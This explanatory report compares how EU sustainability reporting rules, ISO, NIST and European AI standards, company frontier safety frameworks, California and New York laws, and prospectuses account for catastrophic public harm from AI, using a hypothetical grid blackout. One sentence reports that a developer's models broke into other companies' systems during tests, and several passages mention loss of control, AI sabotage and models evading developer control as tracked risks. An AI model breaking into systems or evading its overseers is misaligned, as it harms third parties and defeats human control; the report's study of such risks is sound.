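Publishing a harm may shame a company into reducing it, particularly if competitors do less damage. Greenstone and colleagues found large differences even among diesel railways, where damages were 31 percent of profits at the heavier emitters and 14.7 percent at the lighter ones. They calculated that total direct emissions would fall by 70 percent if every company above its industry's median came down to the median. The calculation doesn't show that reporting would cause this reduction, and a company could legally report the same level of damage every year.

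EFRAG says the ESRS "do not mandate behaviour" apart from the reporting itself. A company that publishes a climate plan must disclose if its targets are incompatible with limiting warming to 1.5°C, but it may keep those targets. By contrast, a British chemical plant whose accident risk is in the intolerable band must reduce the risk or stop operating, even if its owner has disclosed the risk candidly. From 2029, the EU's due diligence directive will require only the very largest companies to act on their harms.

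### The rules after the 2026 cuts

The Omnibus package that cut back the due diligence directive also reduced reporting requirements. The reporting changes are in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), which took effect on March 18, 2026. Member states have until March 19, 2027, to put it into national law.

| | 2014 directive | CSRD as adopted in 2022 | After the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
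| EU companies | Public-interest companies with over 500 employees | Most companies with over 250 employees, and smaller listed ones | Over 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover |
| Non-EU groups | Not covered | Over €150 million in EU turnover | Over €450 million in EU turnover |

The new thresholds removed more than 80 percent of the companies the CSRD would have covered, according to EY's *European Commission adopts revised ESRS Delegated Act* (2026). Companies that had already started reporting but fall below the new thresholds can be excused for 2025 and 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)*.

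The Commission adopted simplified standards on July 3, 2026. They came into force on November 10, according to *Navigating the revised ESRS* (2026) by the accounting firm Forvis Mazars, and become compulsory for the 2027 financial year. Companies that already report may use them a year early. EFRAG's draft cut the number of mandatory data points by 61 percent, though Forvis Mazars doubts that the work will shrink as much. Under the Omnibus, companies may also omit some information if disclosing it would seriously harm their commercial position.

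The Commission kept both tests of double materiality. Nexio Projects' *The EU has published its draft revised ESRS for consultation* (2026) mentions earlier reports that the Commission was considering a move toward the ISSB's approach.

### What AI developers would have to report

These thresholds, like those of the due diligence directive, depend on a company's size and not on how dangerous its models are. A foreign developer that gives its models away and earns little in Europe is exempt, even if thousands of Europeans download them.

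Large American developers come under separate rules for non-EU groups. To be covered, a group needs €450 million in EU turnover and an EU subsidiary or branch with turnover of more than €200 million. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft sell far more than that in Europe. OpenAI and Anthropic probably qualify too, because a few percent of their worldwide revenue would be enough, but this depends partly on how they book European sales. Linklaters' *EU CSRD* (2026) puts the number of non-EU groups covered at around 1,200, citing EFRAG, and says their first reports are due in 2029, for the 2028 financial year. Developers may release several generations of models before those reports are due.

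The draft standard for these groups covers only their impacts, not financial risks and opportunities, so it is almost the reverse of the ISSB's approach. At the Commission's request, EFRAG included an option that would let a group limit its reporting on every topic except climate to impacts connected with the EU. If criminals in Canada used a model to black out a Canadian province, the developer might leave this out on the grounds that the attack was unrelated to its European sales. A critic could answer that the developer sells the same model in Europe. According to EFRAG's *ESRS for Certain Non-EU Undertakings in Accordance with Article 40a* (2026), its sustainability board approved the draft for consultation but had reservations about this option. The consultation closed on October 31, 2026, and the standard is not yet final.

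An AI catastrophe could count as a material impact, although the list of topics in the main standards does not mention AI. The closest topics are the personal safety of consumers and the rights of affected communities. Companies must add their own disclosures when a material impact isn't on the list, and the standards cover harm connected with a company's products even if the company has no direct contract with the people who cause it. The harm from a model that could help criminals kill thousands of people would rank very high for severity, and because it threatens the right to life, a low likelihood would count for less.

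A developer could still argue for leaving it out. It need not examine every possible impact or gather information at undue cost. It may also take account of its existing safeguards if it can reasonably assume that they work, and its own managers are the first to judge whether that assumption is reasonable. These arguments would be less convincing if the developer had already published tests showing that its models could help with such attacks.

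The financial test might cover some AI catastrophes on its own, since even a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a disaster that would bankrupt the developer could well interest investors. The impact test matters more for a disaster that costs the developer very little because nobody traces it to the model.

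## Societal impact assessment in AI management standards (from 2023)

In December 2023, ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard specifically for AI. The EU's reporting standards, by contrast, apply to companies in every industry and don't mention AI. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organization to assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and societies. Outside auditors can certify that an organization follows it, which they can't do for ISO 31000.

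### Two assessments in one system

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, objectives, responsibilities and routines an organization uses to control its work on AI. It applies to a school that buys a chatbot as well as to a company that trains models. Much of the text follows the template ISO uses for its quality and information security management standards, but ISO/IEC 42001 requires a societal impact assessment in addition to a risk assessment.

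ISO/IEC 42001 requires two assessments. In the AI risk assessment (clause 6.1.2), staff identify risks that could help or hinder the organization's AI objectives, estimate their likelihood and consequences, and compare the results with the organization's own criteria. In the AI system impact assessment (clause 6.1.4), staff assess what a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could do to individuals, groups and societies. Like human rights due diligence, the impact assessment covers harms such as deaths in a blackout, whether or not they affect the organization's objectives.

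Under the four controls in Annex A.5, the organization should have a process for impact assessments, keep the results on file, assess effects on individuals and groups, and assess effects on society. The accompanying advice suggests topics such as safety, privacy, finances and human rights for individuals, and the environment, employment, elections and public health for society. An organization may leave out an Annex A control if it can justify doing so, but clause 6.1.4 makes the impact assessment itself compulsory.

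The company must then consider the results of the impact assessment in its risk assessment, which must cover consequences for individuals and societies as well as for the organization. As written, this requirement goes further than COSO's guidance on social and environmental risks, under which staff describe harms such as a poisoned river in terms of their effect on the company's strategy.

### How a finding can get lost

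Suppose the developer's impact assessment finds that criminals could use its model to shut down a regional power grid, killing people and causing $30 billion of damage. Any of several later decisions could prevent that finding from changing anything.

| Decision | What the developer must do | How the finding can lose its force |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Choose which products and teams the system covers | The model, or the team that tests it, is outside the scope |
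| Impact assessment | Cover foreseeable misuse | Staff judge the attack too far-fetched to include |
| Risk assessment | Consider the finding | Staff merge it into a general entry for "product misuse" |
| Risk criteria | Compare the risk with its own criteria | The criteria accept almost anything rare |
| Treatment | Choose controls and justify omissions | The plan relies on terms of use and insurance |
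| Acceptance | Get management to approve the remaining risk | Nobody on the grid has a say |

The duty to consider the finding is probably the weakest point, because managers can fulfil it by discussing the finding briefly and deciding that it doesn't matter.

The criteria matter just as much. Imagine two developers with the same model and the same finding, who both estimate a 1 percent chance of an attack each year. Developer A scores the harm 5 out of 5 for severity and 1 out of 5 for likelihood, for a product of 5. Its criteria let managers accept any score below 8, so they sign and the model goes on sale. Developer B's criteria forbid any release with more than a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of mass deaths, so it must hold the model back until better safeguards reduce the risk a hundredfold. Both have a documented process, a completed assessment and a manager's signature, so both could be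 certified.

A written finding may matter outside the management system because, if the attack happened, victims could use the assessment in court to show that the developer had foreseen it. Managers therefore have reason to take a clear finding seriously, but the company's lawyers also have reason to prefer vague wording.

### When to assess and what to record

ISO/IEC 42001 gives little detail on how to do an impact assessment. ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, is a 39-page guide to doing one (ISO, 2025). It is intended for organizations of any size that develop, provide or use AI systems (IEC, 2025). It contains only advice, so a company can't fail an audit against it.

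ISO recommends assessments at every stage from design through deployment and monitoring after release, with updates as needed. A developer might reassess a chatbot when it lets the chatbot run code, or when a hospital begins using it to decide which patients to see first. ISO also suggests thresholds for sensitive or restricted uses, so that these get a fuller assessment or need a more senior manager's approval.

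The record should describe the system's purpose, its intended and unintended uses, its data and models, and where people will use it. It should then identify who could be affected and list the likely benefits and harms under headings such as fairness, privacy, reliability, safety and the environment. Staff also record what could happen if the system fails or someone misuses it, and what the organization will do about it.

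For the model in the blackout example, the benefits column might include a volunteer finding the flaw before the criminals do. Recording this makes sense because a developer that looked only at harms might withhold a model that would make the grid safer overall. But managers could also use the benefits to excuse a preventable harm, which BSR warned against. A total of benefits minus harms for the whole model would not show that the developer could block requests for attack code and still let volunteers look for flaws.

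### Harm to people, organizations and wider systems

ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023, adapts ISO 31000's general advice on risk to AI. It keeps the parent guideline's focus on objectives but tells organizations to analyze consequences separately for the business, individuals and society. The societal analysis considers how many parts of the population a system reaches and how it affects different groups' values, including whether it worsens existing patterns of harm.

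The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework divides harm into three categories. Harm to people includes harm to individuals, groups and society, such as damage to democratic participation. Harm to an organization covers its operations, money and reputation. Harm to an ecosystem covers interconnected systems such as global finance, supply chains and the natural environment.

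The blackout would do harm in all of these categories:

| Loss | ISO/IEC 23894 | NIST framework |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths of people on the grid | Individuals and society | People |
| The developer's lost contracts | Business | Organization |
| Burnt-out transformers | Society, if anywhere | Organization (the utility) |
| Four days' trade at closed shops | Society, if anywhere | Organization, or ecosystem if losses spread |
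| Factories idle for lack of parts | Society, if anywhere | Ecosystem |

The ecosystem category is useful for assessing catastrophes, because much of the damage may come from one failure causing others. A developer that listed only direct victims could miss a factory two countries away that was harmed indirectly. Neither document tells a developer how to weigh the categories against each other, so a company could fill in all three and still base its decision on harm to itself.

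NIST lets each organization set its own risk tolerance. Unlike the ISO standards, however, it advises organizations facing catastrophic risks to stop development and deployment safely until they can manage those risks sufficiently. This is close to the British rule for an intolerable risk at a chemical plant, except that NIST's framework is voluntary and the developer decides whether a risk is catastrophic and when it is manageable. In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, whose 12 risks include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

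The categories can also change for political reasons. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. Misinformation and climate change mostly harm people outside the firm.

### The European objection

The EU's AI Act addresses some of the same issues in binding law. It sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in critical infrastructure, hiring and law enforcement, and leaves much of the technical detail to standards. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies, mainly CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards. A standard becomes "harmonised" once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, and a company that follows it is then presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. According to the Commission, it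 is then up to the authorities to show otherwise.

In October 2024 the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, explained why adopting the existing international standards wouldn't be enough, even though it would have been quicker. Its *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* says that international standards "tend to focus on protecting the objectives of organisations using AI". The Act needs standards that deal with risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

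The JRC objected that international standards often concern how an organization runs itself, while the Act regulates products, so a well-run company could still sell a dangerous product. It also objected that a document containing only guidance can't support a presumption of conformity, because it sets no requirements to meet. The second objection would rule out ISO/IEC 42005 and 23894 regardless of which losses they cover.

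ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements, but the European Commission considers its goals and definitions inconsistent with the quality management system that the EU AI Act requires. The Commission asked for a new standard instead.

The disagreement extends to the meaning of risk. The Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, not by the organization's objectives, and this difference caused trouble in the drafting committees. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported that the Commission was adding the harm definition to its formal request to clear this up.

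### Two European standards

The draft standard *AI Risk Management*, known as prEN 18228, departs most directly from ERM because, according to its scope section, it is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". A provider (the company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name) identifies hazards, estimates the risks to people, reduces them and monitors the results, but does not consider its own business losses, such as lost contracts.

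Harm here means injury to people's health or interference with their fundamental rights. Damage to property, the environment or infrastructure counts only when it can lead to one of those. The damage to the transformers in the blackout would qualify because people depend on the power. It is less certain that the shop closures would, but under the draft, interference with rights can be economic, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business.

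The draft is clearer than Guide 51 about sabotage by criminals. It specifies that foreseeable misuse can be intentional and can involve any relevant type of user or another AI system.

The companion standard, CEN-CENELEC's public draft *prEN 18286* (2025), covers the company's quality management system. In the draft, quality means compliance with the AI Act, whereas the general quality standard ISO 9001 includes customers' expectations. The draft also distinguishes the risk that the quality system won't work, for example because the company has too few trained staff, from the risk that the AI system will hurt somebody. The second risk belongs in the separate risk management process.

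An annex advises providers to consult the people a system might affect before design work begins, or to consult independent experts and civil society groups if that's impossible. Under the draft, the severity of harm to rights depends partly on how many people it affects and whether anyone can remedy it, much as it does under the UN's human rights principles.

According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the draft quality standard drew 1,288 comments and failed to win enough support from national members in the consultation that ended in January. A revised text passed, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives July 12, 2026, as its adoption date. The risk standard is further behind.

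| Standard | Subject | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | AI management system | In use since 2023, with no plan to harmonise it under the Act |
| EN 18286 | Quality management system | Harmonised since October 14, 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | AI risk management | Still a draft, with publication planned for March 2027 |

For now, the quality standard EN 18286 changes rather little about risk, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first of its kind and says it "changes everything". The 2025 draft satisfied the Act's risk management requirement only if the provider also had a risk system that complied with the Act. The standard for such systems is unfinished, and DIN (2026), the German standards body, was still collecting comments on it until November 11.

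Companies also have more time to comply. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July 27, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. In an October 2026 update to its *AI Act* (2025), European Parliament Research does not expect the whole Act to apply until 2028.

Outsiders have trouble following any of this because standards committees work under confidentiality rules and DIN charges at least €173.40 for the draft. On November 27, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness.

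### The case for the international standards

Supporters of ISO/IEC 42001 can reply that the JRC's description fits the risk assessment better than the standard as a whole. The standard also requires an impact assessment, which concerns people outside the organization. A company that ignored those people would be violating the standard, so the fault would lie with the company or its auditor.

They can also point out that a management system has to suit every kind of organization. A school that uses AI to plan bus routes, a bank that screens loans and a developer that trains frontier models could hardly use the same list of forbidden harms or the same limit on deaths. A general standard can require each organization to set and follow criteria, and leave the limits to regulators who know the industry.

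The European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, seem to accept part of this. In early 2026, they were consulting on adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard alongside their own, although ETUC notes that they did not intend to have it harmonised under the Act. The catalog entry for the quality standard, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), mentions that companies can combine the two standards.

The standard has to apply to many kinds of organization, which is a good reason for leaving out numerical limits. But that doesn't explain why a developer need only "consider" a finding of severe public harm. ISO could have required senior managers to justify in writing every severe harm they accept, which would suit a school as well as a developer.

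The European draft is no stricter on limits. *AI Risk Management* requires objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". It defines acceptable risk by the current values of society but leaves the provider to determine those values. Developer A would have to stop counting its own losses, but it might still choose a lenient limit. A provider would at least have to answer for its choice to the state authorities that enforce the Act, whereas a company that fails an ISO audit loses only its certificate.

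The European standards also leave out the case that matters most for catastrophic harm, a general-purpose model used outside a high-risk system. The Commission's request covers high-risk systems and excludes the Act's duties for general-purpose AI models, which have a separate code of practice. An assistant built on a general-purpose model and installed in a utility's control room is probably a high-risk system, so the standards would apply to it. They probably wouldn't apply if criminals used the same model through an ordinary chatbot to attack the utility.

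### What a certificate covers

An auditor for ISO/IEC 42001 first reviews the company's documents, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether the company follows its own procedures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks. In July 2025 ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the firms that do these audits.

For the blackout risk, the auditor might ask for the impact assessment, check that it considers misuse, look for a matching entry in the risk assessment and confirm that a manager approved the remaining risk. This can expose failures such as a model that went on sale with no assessment. The auditor doesn't test whether the model can write the attack code, and the standard sets no numerical limit that the auditor could use to reject Developer A's criteria. The auditor could object if A had left the deaths out of its analysis,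 but would have much less basis for objecting if A had recorded and accepted them.

Several large AI companies have certificates that differ in scope. Amazon Web Services announced one in November 2024 for four services, including Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from several developers. Anthropic announced one for its AI management system in January 2025, and Microsoft followed in March with one for its 365 Copilot assistant. A certificate for a workplace assistant provides little information about how the company that trained the underlying model decided it was safe to release.

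Anthropic was later among the developers whose models broke into other companies' systems during tests, which shows that a certificate does not rule out harm to outsiders. It doesn't prove that the audit was poor, since a company can follow sound procedures and still have an accident, and nobody has compared certified developers with similar uncertified ones.

Customers can usually see a certificate's scope and dates, but the impact assessment and the risk criteria are internal documents. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company decides which outsiders, if any, may read the assessment.

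## Frontier safety frameworks and laws that define harm to the public (from 2023)

Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company can record a severe public harm and then accept it. Frontier safety frameworks are company policies that measure a catastrophe by what it does to the public. Anthropic published one in September 2023, three months before the ISO standard came out. It starts from the catastrophes the company wants to prevent and ties them to tests, safeguards and decisions about releasing models. OpenAI published a similar policy that December, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, did so in May 2024. About a dozen developers now have one, and most adopted theirs after signing commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

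### From a catastrophe to a release decision

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, has described how its members' frameworks work. For the blackout, the steps might go like this:

1. The developer names an outcome it wants to prevent, such as an attack that shuts down a regional power grid.
2. Its staff and outside experts map a path to that outcome. Criminals have to find a flaw in the control software, write code that exploits it, get into the utility's network and stay unnoticed until they strike. The experts work out which of these tasks stops most criminals today.
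3. The developer sets a capability threshold, the point at which a model could do that task for them. Google defines its thresholds as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm.
4. It tests the model, usually with tools that attackers might add. Google also sets an alert threshold, which should give a warning before a model reaches the real one.
5. If the model crosses the threshold, the developer has to add safeguards. It might block requests for attack code, check who its users are, and protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.
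6. Executives decide whether the remaining risk is low enough for release. At Anthropic the decision belongs to the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer", and at Meta to the chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk.

The developer's finances don't affect the first five steps. A start-up and a company that earns $20 billion a year would need the same safeguards for the same model.

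The threshold also partly replaces an estimate of likelihood. Staff judge whether the model could do the part of a grid attack that a gang can't, so they don't have to estimate the chance that a gang will attack this year. This is a sensible response to the lack of records, but the executives in step 6 may then have to judge whether a risk is acceptable without a figure for its likelihood.

### How much harm is catastrophic?

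The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, without giving a number of deaths or dollars. Its examples are existential threats and the fundamental destabilization of global systems. A footnote on new biological and chemical weapons is a little more specific, referring to events at least as bad as COVID-19.

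OpenAI has published two frameworks with different thresholds for harm. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements, covers any foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, in one incident. When it published the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach.

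Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers severe harm and, since April, some risks of "significant" harm that may arise at lower capability levels. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, also revised in 2026, lists catastrophic outcomes in three areas: chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, and loss of control over AI.

If the blackout killed 200 people and did $30 billion of damage, the frameworks would treat it differently:

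| Framework | Is the harm large enough? | Does it track cyberattacks? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, scaling policy | Probably not | No |
| OpenAI, preparedness | No | Yes |
| OpenAI, legal compliance | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Probably | Yes |
| Meta | Depends on whether it matches a listed outcome | Yes |

The right-hand column probably matters more in practice. Once OpenAI tracks a capability, a model that has it needs safeguards, even if one blackout would fall short of the definition of severe harm. Anthropic's scaling policy has thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, AI systems in a position to commit sabotage, and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. Anthropic deals with other dangers under its usage policy, and a separate framework it published to comply with California law covers cyberattacks.

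### Harms outside the scope

Some companies also restrict the kind of harm they track. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI's 2025 framework covers a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Ziosi and colleagues found nearly the same list in Meta's 2025 framework, without "measurable".

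How much the "net new" test leaves out depends on which existing tools a model is compared with. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares the help a model gives a novice with the help available from tools in 2021. Meta's 2025 framework, according to the Frontier Model Forum, counted other companies' frontier models among the existing tools. If a competitor's model could already write the code for an attack, a Meta model that did the same would not have counted as enabling anything new, even if criminals had used Meta's model.

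The requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable excludes slow, repairable damage, such as gradual job losses. Under the UN's human rights principles, by contrast, irremediability only determines which harms to address first. The Forum says it chose the narrower scope because sudden or irreversible disasters leave no time to react, so developers need to plan their response in advance. They can handle slower harms under their ordinary policies.

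Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would deal with political manipulation through its terms of service, limits on use in campaigns and lobbying, and monitoring after release. But OpenAI's 2026 compliance document includes harmful manipulation, such as election interference, as one of its four categories. The document has to satisfy an EU code that names harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to the category exploratory and still thinks that monitoring may work better than testing before release.

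### What the laws count

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

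This may exclude the blackout, whatever its size, because criminals chose the target and directed the model, though a prosecutor could argue that the model did most of the work unsupervised. The closed shops' lost trade may not count as property damage. A model that helped with 10,000 separate frauds of $1 million each would cause no single incident above the limit. The law is stricter than Meta's 2025 test in one respect. It excludes risks from information that is already available in similar form only if people can find it outside a foundation model (a large model that serves many purposes), so a developer can't excuse its model's answers by showing that a competitor's model gives similar ones.

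New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a similar definition of "critical harm". The term meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property, caused either by one of the same kinds of weapon or by a model that commits a serious crime without meaningful human intervention. That version would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law much closer to California's.

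The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk without a minimum number of deaths. The risk must be specific to the most capable general-purpose models, be able to spread at scale, and have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The blackout easily meets this definition. Developers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. The code requires every signatory to assess four risks: the kinds of weapons covered by SB 53, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

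| | California | New York, as amended | EU law and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers publish one | Large developers publish one | Signatories give one to the EU's AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Usually 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum acceptable risk | Not set | Not set | The developer sets it and must stay within it |

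Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* explains that SB 53 places extra duties on large developers, such as publishing a framework every year. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, says it also requires public reports before developers release a powerful new model, confidential summaries of the risks from models used internally, and protection for whistleblowers. Anthropic (2026), a proposal for new legislation, recommends California's definition of catastrophic risk.

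None of these duties prohibits a California developer from releasing a model, however high the risk. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million, but a company with $20 billion in profit would give that fine the lowest rating on the earlier scale based on shares of profit. The EU code goes further by forbidding signatories to proceed with a model whose systemic risk they find unacceptable. The developer writes the criteria, as under ISO/IEC 42001, but under the code a public authority can challenge them.

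### Thresholds without likelihoods

Ziosi and colleagues, a group led from the University of Oxford, examined the 2025 safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They found that the companies' thresholds mostly described what a model could do, with little explanation of how likely or severe the resulting harm would be. In aviation, by comparison, a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

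Without that link, nobody can tell whether a "high" rating for cyberattacks represents the same risk as a "high" rating for biological weapons. One threshold might allow a 1 in 100 yearly chance of a $30 billion blackout, and the other a 1 in a million chance of a pandemic. OpenAI defined risk more explicitly than most, as marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues did find practices that the standards bodies could copy, such as using signs of danger to trigger a fuller assessment.

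OpenAI has since written that it estimates both severity and probability for three of its four categories. It still releases a model if the remaining risk is within "acceptable levels", which it does not quantify.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

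| Area | Median score | Score for copying the best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Every company scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it would accept, and seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors. The scores rate written commitments, so they could understate or overstate what a company does in practice. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit whose staff had also helped design the benchmark, and they acknowledge that low scores may be natural for such a young field. The scores predate the 2026 revisions.

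The 2026 International AI Safety Report, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, noted that companies' frameworks differ in the risks they cover and the thresholds they set, and that there is still little evidence of how well such measures work in practice.

### When a competitor releases first

Safeguards may also depend on what competitors do. Fortune reported in 2025 that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Its earlier limit was "medium". According to the Frontier Model Forum, OpenAI can make this change only if it confirms that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledges the change, and keeps its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Google also considers other public models, reasoning that if they are equally capable and have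 few safeguards, releasing one more probably adds little risk.

Anthropic argues that the public cares about the total risk from all developers. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose the chance to do safety research at the frontier. Since February 2026 Anthropic has therefore separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Google also says that some of its safeguards protect society only if all relevant developers adopt similar ones.

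This reasoning can be correct for each company and still leave out most of the harm. Suppose developers A and B have equally capable models with equally weak safeguards, and criminals need only one of the models to cause the $30 billion blackout.

| Models on the market | Yearly chance of a blackout | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | None |
| Only A's or only B's | 1% | $300 million |
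| Both | 1.1% | $330 million |

With B's model already on sale, A's release adds $30 million a year to the expected harm. B can make the same calculation about A. Their two assessments would then account for $60 million of a $330 million harm, and neither company would take responsibility for the other $270 million. The Forum warns of a similar problem it calls "risk creep", in which many releases each add a little risk and the total becomes large.

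A is still right that withdrawing its model alone would save the public only $30 million a year, and the public would lose whatever good the model does. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2021, would avoid the gap in the accounts. The Forum objects that developers who kept to it could fall behind less careful rivals. But A also has a commercial reason to release, and it judges for itself how dangerous B's model is.

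Anthropic has partly addressed this. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk other developers have already created. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its leading competitors can make such an argument and its own protections are weaker than theirs. It makes no firm promise to delay in a close race against at least one careless rival, which is the case the policy was rewritten to address.

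### Companies revise their own rules

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The February 2026 rewrite replaced this commitment with conditional promises, although Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

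Smaller changes can matter too. In May 2025 Anthropic stopped requiring one of its security standards to protect against sophisticated insiders, eight days before it first applied that standard to a model. It said the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and much less from the few employees capable of stealing a model. In July 2026 it clarified that its threshold for automated research would not be crossed if AI sped up the work dramatically but overall progress was no faster than before. It argued that progress might well continue at the same pace in that case.

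Both explanations are plausible, and outsiders can examine them because Anthropic (2026) publishes its reasons for each revision. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change, but nobody outside the company has to approve the change.

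Some revisions have made frameworks stricter. Meta's 2025 thresholds depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. In 2026 Meta changed the wording to "substantially contribute", which covers many more cases. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, considers Google's latest version an improvement, particularly the lower capability levels, but finds that it still relies on internal judgment with limited accountability to outsiders.

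Companies can also be more cautious than their frameworks require. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up. The company's policy lets it pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate, and mostly lets it decide when to resume.

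## Catastrophic harm in AI company prospectuses and charters (2025 and 2026)

When a developer delays a model to make it safer, it loses sales, and its shareholders bear part of the loss. In a prospectus, a company warns investors about anything that could reduce the value of their shares, including such delays. The company's charter, its founding legal document, affects whether the directors may accept such a loss for the sake of people outside the company.

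### What a risk factor is for

To sell shares to the American public, a company must first file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The statement includes a prospectus, which must list the material factors that make the investment risky. Under Supreme Court decisions from 1976 and 1988, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would very probably consider it important. For an event that may never happen, materiality depends on how likely the event is and how much it would matter to the company. A disaster that did $50 billion of damage to third parties but cost a large developer only $10 million would therefore normally be immaterial.

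Shareholders also have limited liability. Anthropic sold its shares for $83 each in November 2026, according to the Associated Press. Somebody who bought one can lose at most $83, whether the company's models contribute to 200 deaths or 200 million.

### Anthropic's 93 pages

Anthropic made its S-1 public on October 26, 2026. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, or about 28 percent. The filing by SpaceX, which has both rocket and AI businesses, had 38 out of more than 250, or at most 15 percent.

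The length of a company's risk disclosures is a poor guide to the danger it poses to the public. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, compares Anthropic's 69,800 words of risk factors with Meta's 15,600, but the quantum computing company Quantinuum used 50,400. *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, from CBS News, cites the finance professor Jay Ritter as saying that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. A long list also protects the company, because investors who lose money will find it harder to argue that they weren't warned.

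Anthropic warns that its most capable models could give meaningful help to people trying to build chemical or biological weapons, and that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". By contrast, none of the 50 annual filings that the Maastricht researchers read closely mentioned dangerous AI capabilities.

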